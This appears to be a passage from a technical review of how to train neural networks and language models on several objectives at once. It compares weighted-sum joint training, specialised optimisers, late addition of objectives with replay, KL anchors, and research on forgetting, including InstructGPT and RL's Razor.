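The guarantee fails for neural networks because their losses are non-convex. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin et al., 2019) points out that weighted sums can miss any non-convex part of the front. Suppose only three models are possible, with old and new losses of (1, 4), (4, 1) and (3, 3). The third is on the front, since neither of the others beats it on both losses. But with any weights that add up to 1, its total is 3, while at least one of the others totals 2.5 or less, so minimising the weighted sum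 never selects it. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) warns that the assumptions behind the guarantees for weighted sums do not carry over cleanly to aligning language models. Whether the fronts of real networks have such non-convex parts, and whether better optimisers can reach them, are empirical questions.

### Specialised optimisers against fixed weights

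Xin and colleagues tested whether specialised optimisers improve on fixed task weights, using translation models that learned English to French and English to Chinese together. For the baseline they used fixed weights and varied the share of French from 10% to 90%, which traced out a trade-off curve between the two languages. They then trained with five of the optimisers, including PCGrad and MGDA, which steps along the shortest weighted average of the task gradients. All five landed on the baseline curve. In most runs the effective task weights barely moved during training, so the optimisers behaved much like fixed weights, though the researchers had not chosen the values.

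Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers mostly to poorly tuned baselines. Choosing the best of three widely spaced learning rates introduced six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. The optimisers also slowed training. MGDA, which needs a separate gradient for each task, reduced the speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A network four times as deep, trained on a plain weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and did better on both languages.

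Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, went further and found that even an unweighted sum matched or beat the specialised methods, given ordinary regularisation. Later results only partly support that stronger claim. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tuned both approaches by grid search on vision and chemistry problems. On a street-scene dataset, equal weights performed about as well as a specialised optimiser on two tasks but worse on three, and the gap widened when the number of object classes was raised to 19. Well-chosen fixed weights could still match the optimisers, which is consistent with the finding of Xin and colleagues.

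For language models, the evidence differs between pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, Li and colleagues found hardly any conflict between the gradients of different languages. The cosine similarity between these gradients (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite ones) rarely fell below −0.1, and PCGrad performed about as well as plain mixing. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a study of models that both interpret and generate images, explains why. When two gradients are nearly at right angles, there is no opposing part to remove, so projection reduces to plain addition, and a much larger gradient still dominates a smaller one.

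Li and colleagues proposed changing the data mixture during training instead, according to the size and noise of each task's gradient. Their main result is higher accuracy than several fixed mixtures. But in a model with a billion parameters trained on three languages, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) improved from 11.1 to 9.5 in English while worsening from 4.5 to 5.3 in Hindi and from 9.3 to 13.9 in German. None of their fairer variants improved all three languages over an equal mixture either. Average accuracy rose from 27.5% to 28.7% on a test where guessing scores 25%. These results look more like a different trade-off between the languages than an improvement in the trade-off itself.

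The best counter-evidence comes from fine-tuning. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 1,630 examples translated into eight languages. They tested PCGrad, MGDA and a third method, CAGrad, applying each one separately to blocks of the network's weights. All twelve combinations of model and method scored higher on the training languages than fine-tuning on a balanced mixture, by 0.8 to 1.8 points. The methods also preserved existing ability better. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.4 before fine-tuning, 68.1 after balanced fine-tuning and 69.5 after fine-tuning with CAGrad. Speed is no longer much of an objection either, since a run that took 0.6 hours with ordinary fine-tuning took 0.7 or 0.8 hours with these methods.

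Twelve out of twelve is unlikely to be luck. But the baselines used equal weights and one learning rate per model family, and comparisons of that kind gave misleading results in the earlier literature. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports similar gains in reinforcement learning on several domains. Until someone sweeps the fixed weights on models of this size, the 2022 finding is in doubt for fine-tuning but not overturned.

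Sweeping the loss weights takes many training runs, though, because each mixture needs its own. On a grid of tenths, two objectives allow nine mixtures, three allow 36 and five allow 126. Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning*, cite a continual-pretraining project that tried just two. They instead fine-tune a model on each task separately and merge the resulting models in many different proportions. This estimates the Pareto front with little compute and suggests which mixtures are worth a full run. The method helps with fine-tuning, but a developer who wants to tune $\lambda$ for joint training from the start has to repeat pretraining, or trust that the best mixture for a small model also suits a large one. The strength of an anchor, by contrast, can be tuned on short runs from the same finished model.

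### The case for joint training

The case for joint training rests mainly on two claims. The first is that the objectives help each other, because features the network learns for one are useful for the other. The second is that joint training has no later stage that could overwrite what an earlier one learned. If both are true, adding an objective only at the end loses the shared learning and risks damaging the old behaviour without any benefit.

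The first claim has decent support in language models. Li and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of domains did better than models trained on any single one. However, the claim does not always hold. When Gama and Grassi trained a small network to reconstruct two overlapping handwritten digits, it did about 20% worse than networks trained on one digit each, whichever optimiser they used.

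As for overwriting, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, ran a direct comparison on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on mathematics, science, logic and code, either mixed together or one after another. Mixing improved on the starting model by an average of 7.4%, while training in sequence left it 23.1% worse. (Most of that average comes from logic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 31% to 9%. With reinforcement learning, training in sequence did no such damage.)

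Overwriting can still happen when training has only one stage. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with rare examples of an invented task. Small models learned a little from each batch that contained the task, then lost it before the next such batch, as updates for common text reused the same weights. In a model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from ordinary text often pointed along the rare task's direction by accident, while in a model with a billion parameters the two were almost perpendicular.

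Huang and colleagues also kept the total number of task examples fixed and concentrated them in every tenth, twentieth, fiftieth or hundredth batch. Wider gaps led to higher loss on the task. They attribute this to competition for capacity, in which a network first uses its weights for whatever reduces the total loss most, leaving only the remaining capacity for a rare goal. In a big enough model, the common goals are already well learned, so their gradients are weak and barely change the weights used for the rare goal. Joint training therefore protects against overwriting, but less reliably when the new goal is rare and the model is small.

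### Order Matters

Both claims predict that a model trained on everything from the start should do at least as well as one given an objective later. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, holding the total number of training steps equal. They trained some small translation models on English to French alone, then on a mixture of French and a second language, and trained others on a fixed mixture throughout. They tried nine mixtures and five learning rates, so the baseline was a full trade-off curve. The late method is fine-tuning with replay, without an anchor.

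| Second language | Sentence pairs (French has 40.9 million) | Steps on French alone, then on the mixture | Compared with fixed mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 26.0 million | 300,000 + 300,000 | No improvement |
| Romanian | 0.61 million | 400,000 + 50,000 | Better Romanian than any fixed mixture |
| Hindi | 0.31 million | 300,000 + 50,000 | Better Hindi than any fixed mixture |

With Chinese, where data was ample, results depended on how much of each language the model had seen, and the order did not affect the trade-off. With Romanian and Hindi, the late start reached trade-offs that no fixed mixture could. French performance fell somewhat at the points where Romanian performance was best, but it did not collapse.

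The late method resets the learning rate and the optimiser's running averages when the mixture begins, which could itself improve the results. Choi and colleagues tested this with a restart control, in which a model trained on a fixed mixture got the same reset part-way through and then continued on the same mixture. The control did clearly worse than the late method, so the reset does not explain the difference.

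Repetition explains most of the result. The best fixed mixture for Romanian was 40% Romanian, which at 1,024 examples per step means about 300 passes through the Romanian data in 450,000 steps. A model that sees the same sentences 300 times starts to memorise them. Lowering the share of Romanian would reduce the repetition, but the model would then learn less from each Romanian example. Stopping early would leave the model undertrained on French. The late method avoids this trade-off by using a 50% share for only 50,000 steps, or about 42 passes. It also starts Romanian training from a model that can already translate into French, which is a better starting point than random weights.

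This is consistent with the theorem about weighted sums, which concerns the loss on the training data. On that data, the late method did worse at Romanian than the fixed mixtures, but it translated unseen sentences better. That suggests a regularising effect. However, the fixed mixtures still fell short when Choi and colleagues increased dropout, a standard regulariser that randomly switches off parts of the network.

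Timing alone was not enough either. Training on Romanian alone in the second phase made the model forget its French and left it worse at Romanian than training on the mixture did. Replay therefore helped with both languages.

To see whether this holds at scale, they trained a model with 13 billion parameters on English, Hindi, Gujarati, Swahili and Gaelic. The English text was nearly 17,000 times as long as the Gaelic. Their baseline sampled each language in proportion to its size raised to the power $1/\tau$, a common heuristic. With $\tau=3.33$, this lifts Gaelic from 0.006% of the characters to nearly 4% of the mixture. Training on English first and then on the same mixture gave the best results in four of the five languages, with large gains in the three smallest and a slight one in English. The restart control improved on the baseline, but by less. This is weaker evidence than the translation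 result, because they chose $\tau$ with smaller models and did not have the resources to trace the whole trade-off curve.

Lengthening the first phase kept helping the scarce languages, even when it shortened the second phase. Under a fixed budget, the longer first phase hurt English and Hindi, because English had less time to recover from the restart and the model trained on less Hindi. When the budget was not fixed, more French at the start improved the whole trade-off in translation. A fixed mixture cannot benefit from extra steps in this way, because every extra step repeats the scarce data.

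Refusals are closer to Romanian than to Chinese, because a developer will have far fewer of them than pages of web text. On this evidence, adding refusals late, with plenty of old data mixed in, should work better than repeating the same few throughout pretraining. But the analogy is limited, because refusing can directly contradict the model's habit of answering, whereas learning a second language doesn't require the model to change how it translates into the first. Kotha and Liang also found that, for specialist data, early exposure reduced forgetting, so a late start is not always safer.

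## When an anchor and joint training amount to the same thing

An anchored loss and a joint loss can have the same minimum even if they look quite different. When the minima match, the choice of loss cannot explain why one finished model kept more of its old behaviour than another. Three short derivations show when this happens. Each requires conditions that real training only partly meets, so the practical differences between the two methods must come from where training fails to meet them.

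### An anchor as a stand-in for the old reward

Suppose a developer trained the reference policy on an old reward, $r_{\text{old}}$, and added a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy. Entropy, $H(\pi)=-\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$, is higher the more evenly a policy spreads its probability, so the bonus keeps the policy from settling on a single answer. The best policy has the same form as the anchored solution, but with a uniform reference:

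$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{r_{\text{old}}(y)/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)=\frac{r_{\text{old}}(y)}{\alpha}-\ln Z$$

Now the developer trains this model on a new reward with an anchor of strength $\beta$. Substituting the expression for $\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into the anchored objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{new}}]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[r_{\text{new}}+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,r_{\text{old}}\right]+\beta H(\pi)-\beta\ln Z$$

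The last term is a constant. Anchored training on the new reward alone therefore maximises a weighted sum of both rewards plus an entropy bonus, with a weight of $\beta/\alpha$ on the old reward. The developer doesn't need to know the old reward, because the reference policy's log-probabilities determine it up to a constant.

Language models rarely start from a uniform distribution. More often, the developer has already trained the reference on one reward with an anchor of strength $\beta_{\text{old}}$ to an earlier model, $\pi_0$. The same substitution then turns the objective into

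$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[r_{\text{new}}+\frac{\beta}{\beta_{\text{old}}}\,r_{\text{old}}\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\text{constant}$$

Suppose the developer trains first for helpfulness and then for refusals, using the same $\beta$ in both stages and the helpful model as the reference for the second. If each stage reaches its optimum, the result is the same as training once on the sum of the two rewards, whichever stage comes first. Halving $\beta$ in the second stage halves both the weight on helpfulness and the pull towards $\pi_0$, relative to the refusal reward.

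The two methods are equivalent only if both stages cover the same prompts. If the refusal stage contains only dangerous requests, its anchor applies the helpfulness reward only to those requests, while joint training applies it to all prompts.

Any reference policy that gives every answer some probability meets the requirement of being an optimum, because it is optimal for the reward $\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. But this implied reward may not match the one the developer intended. Where the two differ, as they do for a mistaken refusal, joint training on the intended reward would keep pushing the model away from the mistake that the anchor preserves.

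Sequences of choices need one more step, because an early choice affects which rewards are available later. The probability of an action then depends on its immediate reward and on everything expected to follow. If $V(s)$ is the value of situation $s$, meaning the total reward and entropy bonus expected from there on, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, the old reward for action $a$ is

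$$r_{\text{old}}(s,a)=\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\,|\,s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation. Over a whole sequence, the values cancel in pairs and leave only the value of the starting point, which the new policy cannot change. The log-probabilities can therefore replace the old reward here too.

*Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses this cancellation to further train controllers that learned by imitating demonstrations, where nobody ever wrote down the old reward. The method learns only the *residual*, the difference between an action's value under the combined reward and its weighted value under the old one. The update rule contains the new reward and the old policy's log-probabilities, but not the old reward or the old values. In tests on tasks such as simulated highway driving and parking, the controllers met the added requirement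 while still performing the original task.

In their version, the developer chooses the weight on the old policy's log-probabilities and the size of the entropy bonus separately. The ordinary KL penalty used as an anchor has only one setting, and is the special case in which the two are equal. *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025), which interprets the KL-regularised objective in terms of rewards, sets up the problem in the same way. The prior policy has to be an optimal maximum-entropy policy for the old reward, but the developer may have obtained it by imitation alone.

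### Replaying the reference policy's own text

The second match concerns replay. If a developer samples text $x$ from the reference policy and trains the new model to predict it, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[-\ln\pi_\theta(x)]=H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Mixing self-generated text into fine-tuning is equivalent to anchored training. The loss on that text differs from a forward KL anchor only by the entropy of the reference, which is constant because it doesn't depend on the model in training.

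Replacing the samples with real text from the old dataset gives, by the same algebra, the divergence from the data instead of from the reference. (Lambert uses this to show that SFT minimises a forward KL divergence.) Suppose a phrase continues one way 60% of the time in the old data and another way 40%, but the reference has learned 70% and 30%. Training on self-generated text holds the model at 70/30, while training on real text moves it towards 60/40. If the reference had learned the data perfectly, an anchor that uses self-generated text would have the same gradient, on average, as the old loss in joint training.

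The equality also requires samples from the model's full distribution. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, came close to this by having a model generate text from only the start-of-text token. They excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so the match is approximate. This seems to matter little, since scores on old benchmarks stayed between 26.9 and 27.4 when the sampling temperature was changed from 0.6 to 1.2.

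Their main test used OLMo-1B, an open model whose pretraining data are public, so they could compare self-generated text with real pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems, then measured its accuracy on a school mathematics test and on abilities it already had, such as commonsense reasoning.

| Training | Old benchmarks (average) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| (Before it) | 29.5 | 1.6 |
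| Fine-tuning alone | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With real pretraining text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| With the old model's answers to the new problems | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| With self-generated text, same amount as new data | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| With self-generated text, half as much | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| With a penalty on squared distance in weights | 27.3 | 28.4 |

Self-generated text did better than real pretraining text on both measures. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that the real text was too noisy. I would not rely on this ranking.

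Almost 90% of the gap on old benchmarks between the run on real text and the better run on self-generated text comes from one test, BIG-Bench Hard, where they scored 10.7 and 23.2 respectively. On commonsense reasoning, they scored 46.7 and 47.0.

In the row with the old model's answers, the anchor covered the wrong prompts. Each mathematics problem appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with the old model's answer, which was usually wrong. Because the two answers usually conflicted, the model learned the new skill badly.

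Bansal and Sanghavi also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions. Its score on a competition mathematics test fell from 45.0 to 35.8 with fine-tuning alone, but rose to 51.7 when they added text the model had generated. On graduate-level science questions, adding this text recovered only one of the 5.6 points lost, perhaps because the text a model writes unprompted doesn't cover everything it can do.

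### Weighting the anchor by curvature

An anchor on the weights can match joint training too, provided that it penalises each direction of movement by how much it harms the old loss. Near a minimum $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the old loss, the slope is zero, so the first term that matters is the curvature:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

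Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives (not the entropy). Putting this into the joint loss and dividing by $\lambda$ leaves the new loss plus a quadratic anchor:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\top}H\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})+\text{constant}$$

The match is exact if the old loss is quadratic, and otherwise gets worse as the weights move further. A model with two weights shows what the curvature contributes. Take

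$$L_{\text{old}}=\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2),\qquad L_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12\left((x-1)^2+(y-1)^2\right)$$

The old loss is lowest at (0, 0), which is the reference, and it rises 100 times as steeply along $x$ as along $y$. The new loss is lowest at (1, 1). Joint training with equal weights sets both slopes of the summed loss to zero, so $100x+(x-1)=0$ and $y+(y-1)=0$, which gives $x=1/101$ and $y=1/2$.

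| Training | $x$ | $y$ | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before it) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New loss alone | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 0 |
| Joint, equal weights | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.615 |
| Curvature-weighted anchor | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.615 |
| Unweighted distance anchor | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.35 | 0.615 |

Joint training makes nearly all its progress along $y$, where the old loss is flat. The unweighted anchor penalizes movement in both directions equally, and training with it moves the model equally far along $x$ and $y$. At the same new loss, the old loss is 18 times as high as with joint training, almost all of it from the small movement in $x$.

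Computing the full Hessian is infeasible for a large network, because it has an entry for every pair of weights and there are billions of weights. Elastic weight consolidation instead keeps one number per weight. That works perfectly here because the steep direction lies along one of the axes. If the same valley ran at 45 degrees to both axes, each weight on its own would have a curvature of 50.5, so the method would penalise both equally and incur the full 2.35.

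The reference also has to be at the minimum of the old loss. Suppose the original training stopped early, at (0.1, 0). A curvature-weighted anchor to that point gives an old loss of 0.72 and a new loss of 0.52. Joint training with $\lambda$ of about 2.3 reaches the same new loss with an old loss of 0.27, because it keeps correcting the error in $x$.

In the OLMo experiment, ignoring curvature did far less harm than in this example. The unweighted distance penalty came within a point of the best self-generated run on both measures, even though only the text-based penalty accounts for how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. Bansal and Sanghavi could not run the distance penalty on their larger, 8-billion-parameter model because their setup could not handle two copies of the weights during training.

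Even when the losses match, the two methods may still differ in which prompts they protect, whether the target is old data or the old model's outputs, which weights training starts from, and how much spare capacity the model has.

### Prompts: the case of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) raises the question of coverage. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using reinforcement learning on prompts from customers. A KL penalty anchored the model to the version they had fine-tuned on example answers. The customers' prompts were mostly requests to write, brainstorm or answer questions, and the trained model got worse at academic tests of reading comprehension and translation.

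They then added the reward for predicting pretraining text, and the objective became

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}[\ln\pi_\theta(x)]$$

so the final recipe combined an anchor on the new prompts with the old loss on the old data. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt:

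| Test | GPT-3 | KL penalty alone | KL penalty and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty had been too weak. They took the 1.3-billion-parameter model, removed the pretraining term and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, 100 times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, the two tests they used, never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference, instead of the fine-tuned model, made little difference. With the pretraining term, a coefficient $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored the scores on both tests at that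 size, and a single value of 27.8 worked well from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters.

The pretraining term did not replace the anchor. Even with the pretraining term (weighted by $\gamma$), human ratings were poor when the anchor's weight $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02. The pretraining term also didn't completely prevent the loss of earlier abilities. When training ran twice as long, the small model started above GPT-3 on both reading tests and ended slightly below it.

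The last row of the table shows that training on old data can partly restore behaviour the new training was meant to change. Adding pretraining text lowered the share of true and informative answers from 75.2% to 68.9%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 52.4% to 28.5%, not far above GPT-3's 19.3%.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the pretraining data was critical. That is plausible, since the KL penalty measured departure only on customers' prompts. But the pretraining term changed the training target as well as the text, because it trained the model on the actual next words rather than on GPT-3's predictions. The experiment could not separate the effects of these two changes. A run with a KL penalty computed on pretraining text would have separated them.

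### Targets: old data or old outputs

*Forgetting in Language Models*, a New York University study published in May 2026, includes that missing comparison on newer models. Its basic method adds one of two replay losses to fine-tuning. Next-token loss trains the model to predict the actual next token of the replay text, while the KL penalty trains it to match the frozen reference's whole distribution over possible next tokens on the same text. On self-generated text, the two have the same gradient on average, but next-token loss is noisier because it uses one sampled token instead of the full distribution.

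The researchers first trained a model of 2 million parameters on four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks sampled from a frozen copy of the model, the forgetting disappeared.

They next pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, whether the replay text was real or self-generated, and next-token loss did only slightly worse. Real and self-generated text performed about equally, which is another reason to doubt that the old model's text is generally better than the data it learned from. Low-rank adaptation learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more.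 Bansal and Sanghavi had found that it forgot much less for OLMo, so a method that forgets little with one model may not do so with another.

The informative test for the choice of target used Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog code and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Because Meta has not released the model's pretraining data, the researchers tried two replacements. One was text the model wrote when given only its opening marker, which resembled web pages, stories and code even though the model had since been trained as a chat assistant. The other was text used to pretrain OLMo 3, a different model.

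With the KL penalty, both kinds of text almost completely prevented forgetting. With next-token loss, the OLMo text made forgetting worse than fine-tuning with no replay. Only the target differed between the two OLMo runs. The researchers think this is probably because next-token loss made the model learn a second new dataset on top of Verilog, while the KL penalty only required its predictions on that text to stay the same.

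With a KL penalty, the replay text mainly supplies contexts in which to keep the model's predictions close to what they were. It doesn't have to come from the old training data, and its next words don't have to be ones the model would have predicted. Next-token loss does require the next words to be more or less what the model would have predicted. InstructGPT met that condition because OpenAI replayed text from GPT-3's pretraining distribution. A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model and mixes in whatever web text is at hand may not meet it.

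This is one experiment on one model with a billion parameters, and the direction of the result is more reliable than any general rule drawn from it. Still, it suggests that a developer without the original data should prefer the KL version. That version requires the reference model to process the replay text too, either during training or beforehand. Next-token loss on self-generated text doesn't require this extra step once the text has been generated.

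### Starting weights and spare capacity

With convex losses, as in the two-weight example, training ends at the same point wherever it begins, but with neural networks it may not. The New York University researchers pretrained models with 6 million parameters at different learning rates, stopping each at the same loss on English text, and then fine-tuned them all to the same loss on Spanish. Models pretrained at a high learning rate forgot less English, with or without a KL penalty. Some starting points were therefore better than others for adding a new objective, even though all had the same loss on the old one.

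Earlier work had linked high learning rates to flatter minima. If that is the cause here, the curvature formula predicts the result, because moving a given distance from a flat minimum raises the old loss less. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate also helped, but below a certain rate, halving it preserved nothing more.

Both methods are limited by the model's capacity. The researchers cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, or at most 3 megabytes for 6 million parameters. They pretrained two models of this size, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000 (100 billion tokens in total), then fine-tuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The first improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second got worse at English with every gain in Spanish, and the strength of the penalty affected only how much English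 it lost.

Joint training is also limited by capacity. When the researchers trained models of that size on mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving, no mixture gave a low loss on both. Joint training divides the capacity according to the weights in the loss, whereas an anchored model already uses its capacity for the old goal, and a strong anchor prevents any of it from being reallocated to the new one. In a sweep over penalty strengths, every model reached the target loss on Spanish when the penalty was weak, though with severe forgetting. With a strong penalty, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach it within 100 passes through the data.

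Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones trained on fewer tokens forgot less. A KL penalty on pretraining text removed most of the forgetting at every size tested, so the penalty mattered more than size. Most of these models had at most 46 million parameters and learned only one new task, so the thresholds will not apply directly to commercial models. Commercial models might still have the same problem, because developers often train small models far past the usual ratio of tokens to parameters to make them cheaper to run. The study cites ratios as high as 60,000 tokens per parameter. A developer who plans to add goals to such a model later may find that even a well-chosen anchor leaves too little room to learn them.

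## Whether distance from the reference predicts forgetting

The case for anchoring relied on the premise that a model close to the reference on the new task's prompts also stays close on other prompts. The main evidence for this is in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025). *RL's Razor* proposes an "empirical forgetting law", under which the forward KL divergence from the reference, measured only on the new task, predicts how much old ability a model loses. If this holds, a developer could estimate the loss without testing the old abilities.

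### Reinforcement learning against SFT

Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with either SFT or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. In three of the four tasks, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct solutions from larger models. In the fourth, they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator.

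Six benchmarks measured the language model's old abilities in commonsense reasoning (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), general knowledge (MMLU), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), instruction following (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). The robot's old ability was opening and closing drawers.

They trained dozens of models with different learning rates and other settings to trace each method's Pareto front, and plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the old ones. They kept the models within two points of the front and fitted a curve through them. As the new skill improved, old scores stayed almost flat with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most steeply in mathematics. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT on the chemistry questions.

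### ParityMNIST

Training language models to convergence with reinforcement learning hundreds of times takes too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor of forgetting in a toy problem. They built the problem from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

They first trained a three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothes. For the digits, any label of the right parity (even or odd) counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded any label of the right parity. For one version of SFT, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. For another, they used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5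 for odd ones. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints saved during training.

The methods had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. But when Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digits, all the models fell along one curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models, the same kind of fit explained 71%, and they attributed the difference to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

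Reverse KL predicted forgetting nearly as well in the toy problem, at 0.93. Changes in the weights predicted it much less well. Even squared distance weighted by Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation penalises, reached only 0.58.

A correlation could arise without distance causing forgetting, so they also changed the distance directly. For each digit image, they computed the label distribution that would make the network perfectly accurate with the smallest KL change. This distribution keeps the network's own probabilities for labels of the correct parity, rescaled to sum to one. SFT on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting. In this setting, what the model learned to output mattered more than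 the training algorithm.

The toy problem makes the law easier to fit, though, because digits and clothes share the same ten outputs. Training the network to call every digit 0 or 1 probably makes the other eight outputs less likely for clothes too. Language models also share outputs between tasks, but their outputs depend on context in far more complicated ways, which may partly explain the weaker fit of 0.71.

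### How a model stays close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning that the model trains on outputs sampled from its current version. SFT on answers from another source is *off-policy*. The difference matters most when a task has several correct answers.

Suppose the pretrained network is shown a 4 and gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%, so it gets the parity right 80% of the time. Training could raise this to 99.5% in many ways. In the three below, every label that training discourages keeps a probability of 0.1%, because forward KL is infinite if a label with nonzero probability under the reference drops to zero.

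| Labels that training favours | Right parity | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 99.5% | 3.69 | 1.77 |
| 0 or 4, equally | 99.5% | 2.81 | 1.09 |
| Any even digit, equally | 99.5% | 0.56 | 0.20 |

SFT moves the model to whichever row its labels describe. In reinforcement learning, about 80 of every 100 sampled labels are even, spread over all five even digits, and the reward reinforces them equally. Because nothing favours 0 over 8, the model moves toward the bottom row.

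The earlier split of forward KL explains the difference between the rows. That split, which *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) also uses, separates the change in the success rate from changes in the mix among right answers and among wrong answers. In the "always 0" row, moving probability among the even digits accounts for 3.13 of the 3.69 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. They assume that each update fits the rewarded samples completely, and note that neural networks do not generally meet the proof's conditions.

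Small gradient steps behave differently, because they strengthen a common right answer faster than a rare one. In the earlier three-answer example, the reference gives the two right answers, B and C, probabilities of 20% and 10%, so the nearest correct policy keeps B twice as likely as C. If training follows the exact reward gradient on the three answers' scores until accuracy reaches 99%, B ends up about 14 times as likely as C. The reverse KL is then 1.35 nats, compared with a minimum of 1.14 at that accuracy. Without a penalty, reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the reference, but not as close as possible, which may be why the constructed labels did better.

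GRPO also differs from SFT in pushing down the probability of wrong answers. To separate the effect of this from that of on-policy sampling, Shenfeld and colleagues ran two more methods on the chemistry questions. One trained only on the model's own correct answers and gave results similar to GRPO's. The other trained on fixed sets of right and wrong answers from other sources and gave results similar to SFT's. The difference between GRPO and SFT was therefore explained by on-policy data rather than by learning from wrong answers.

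### Retaining by Doing

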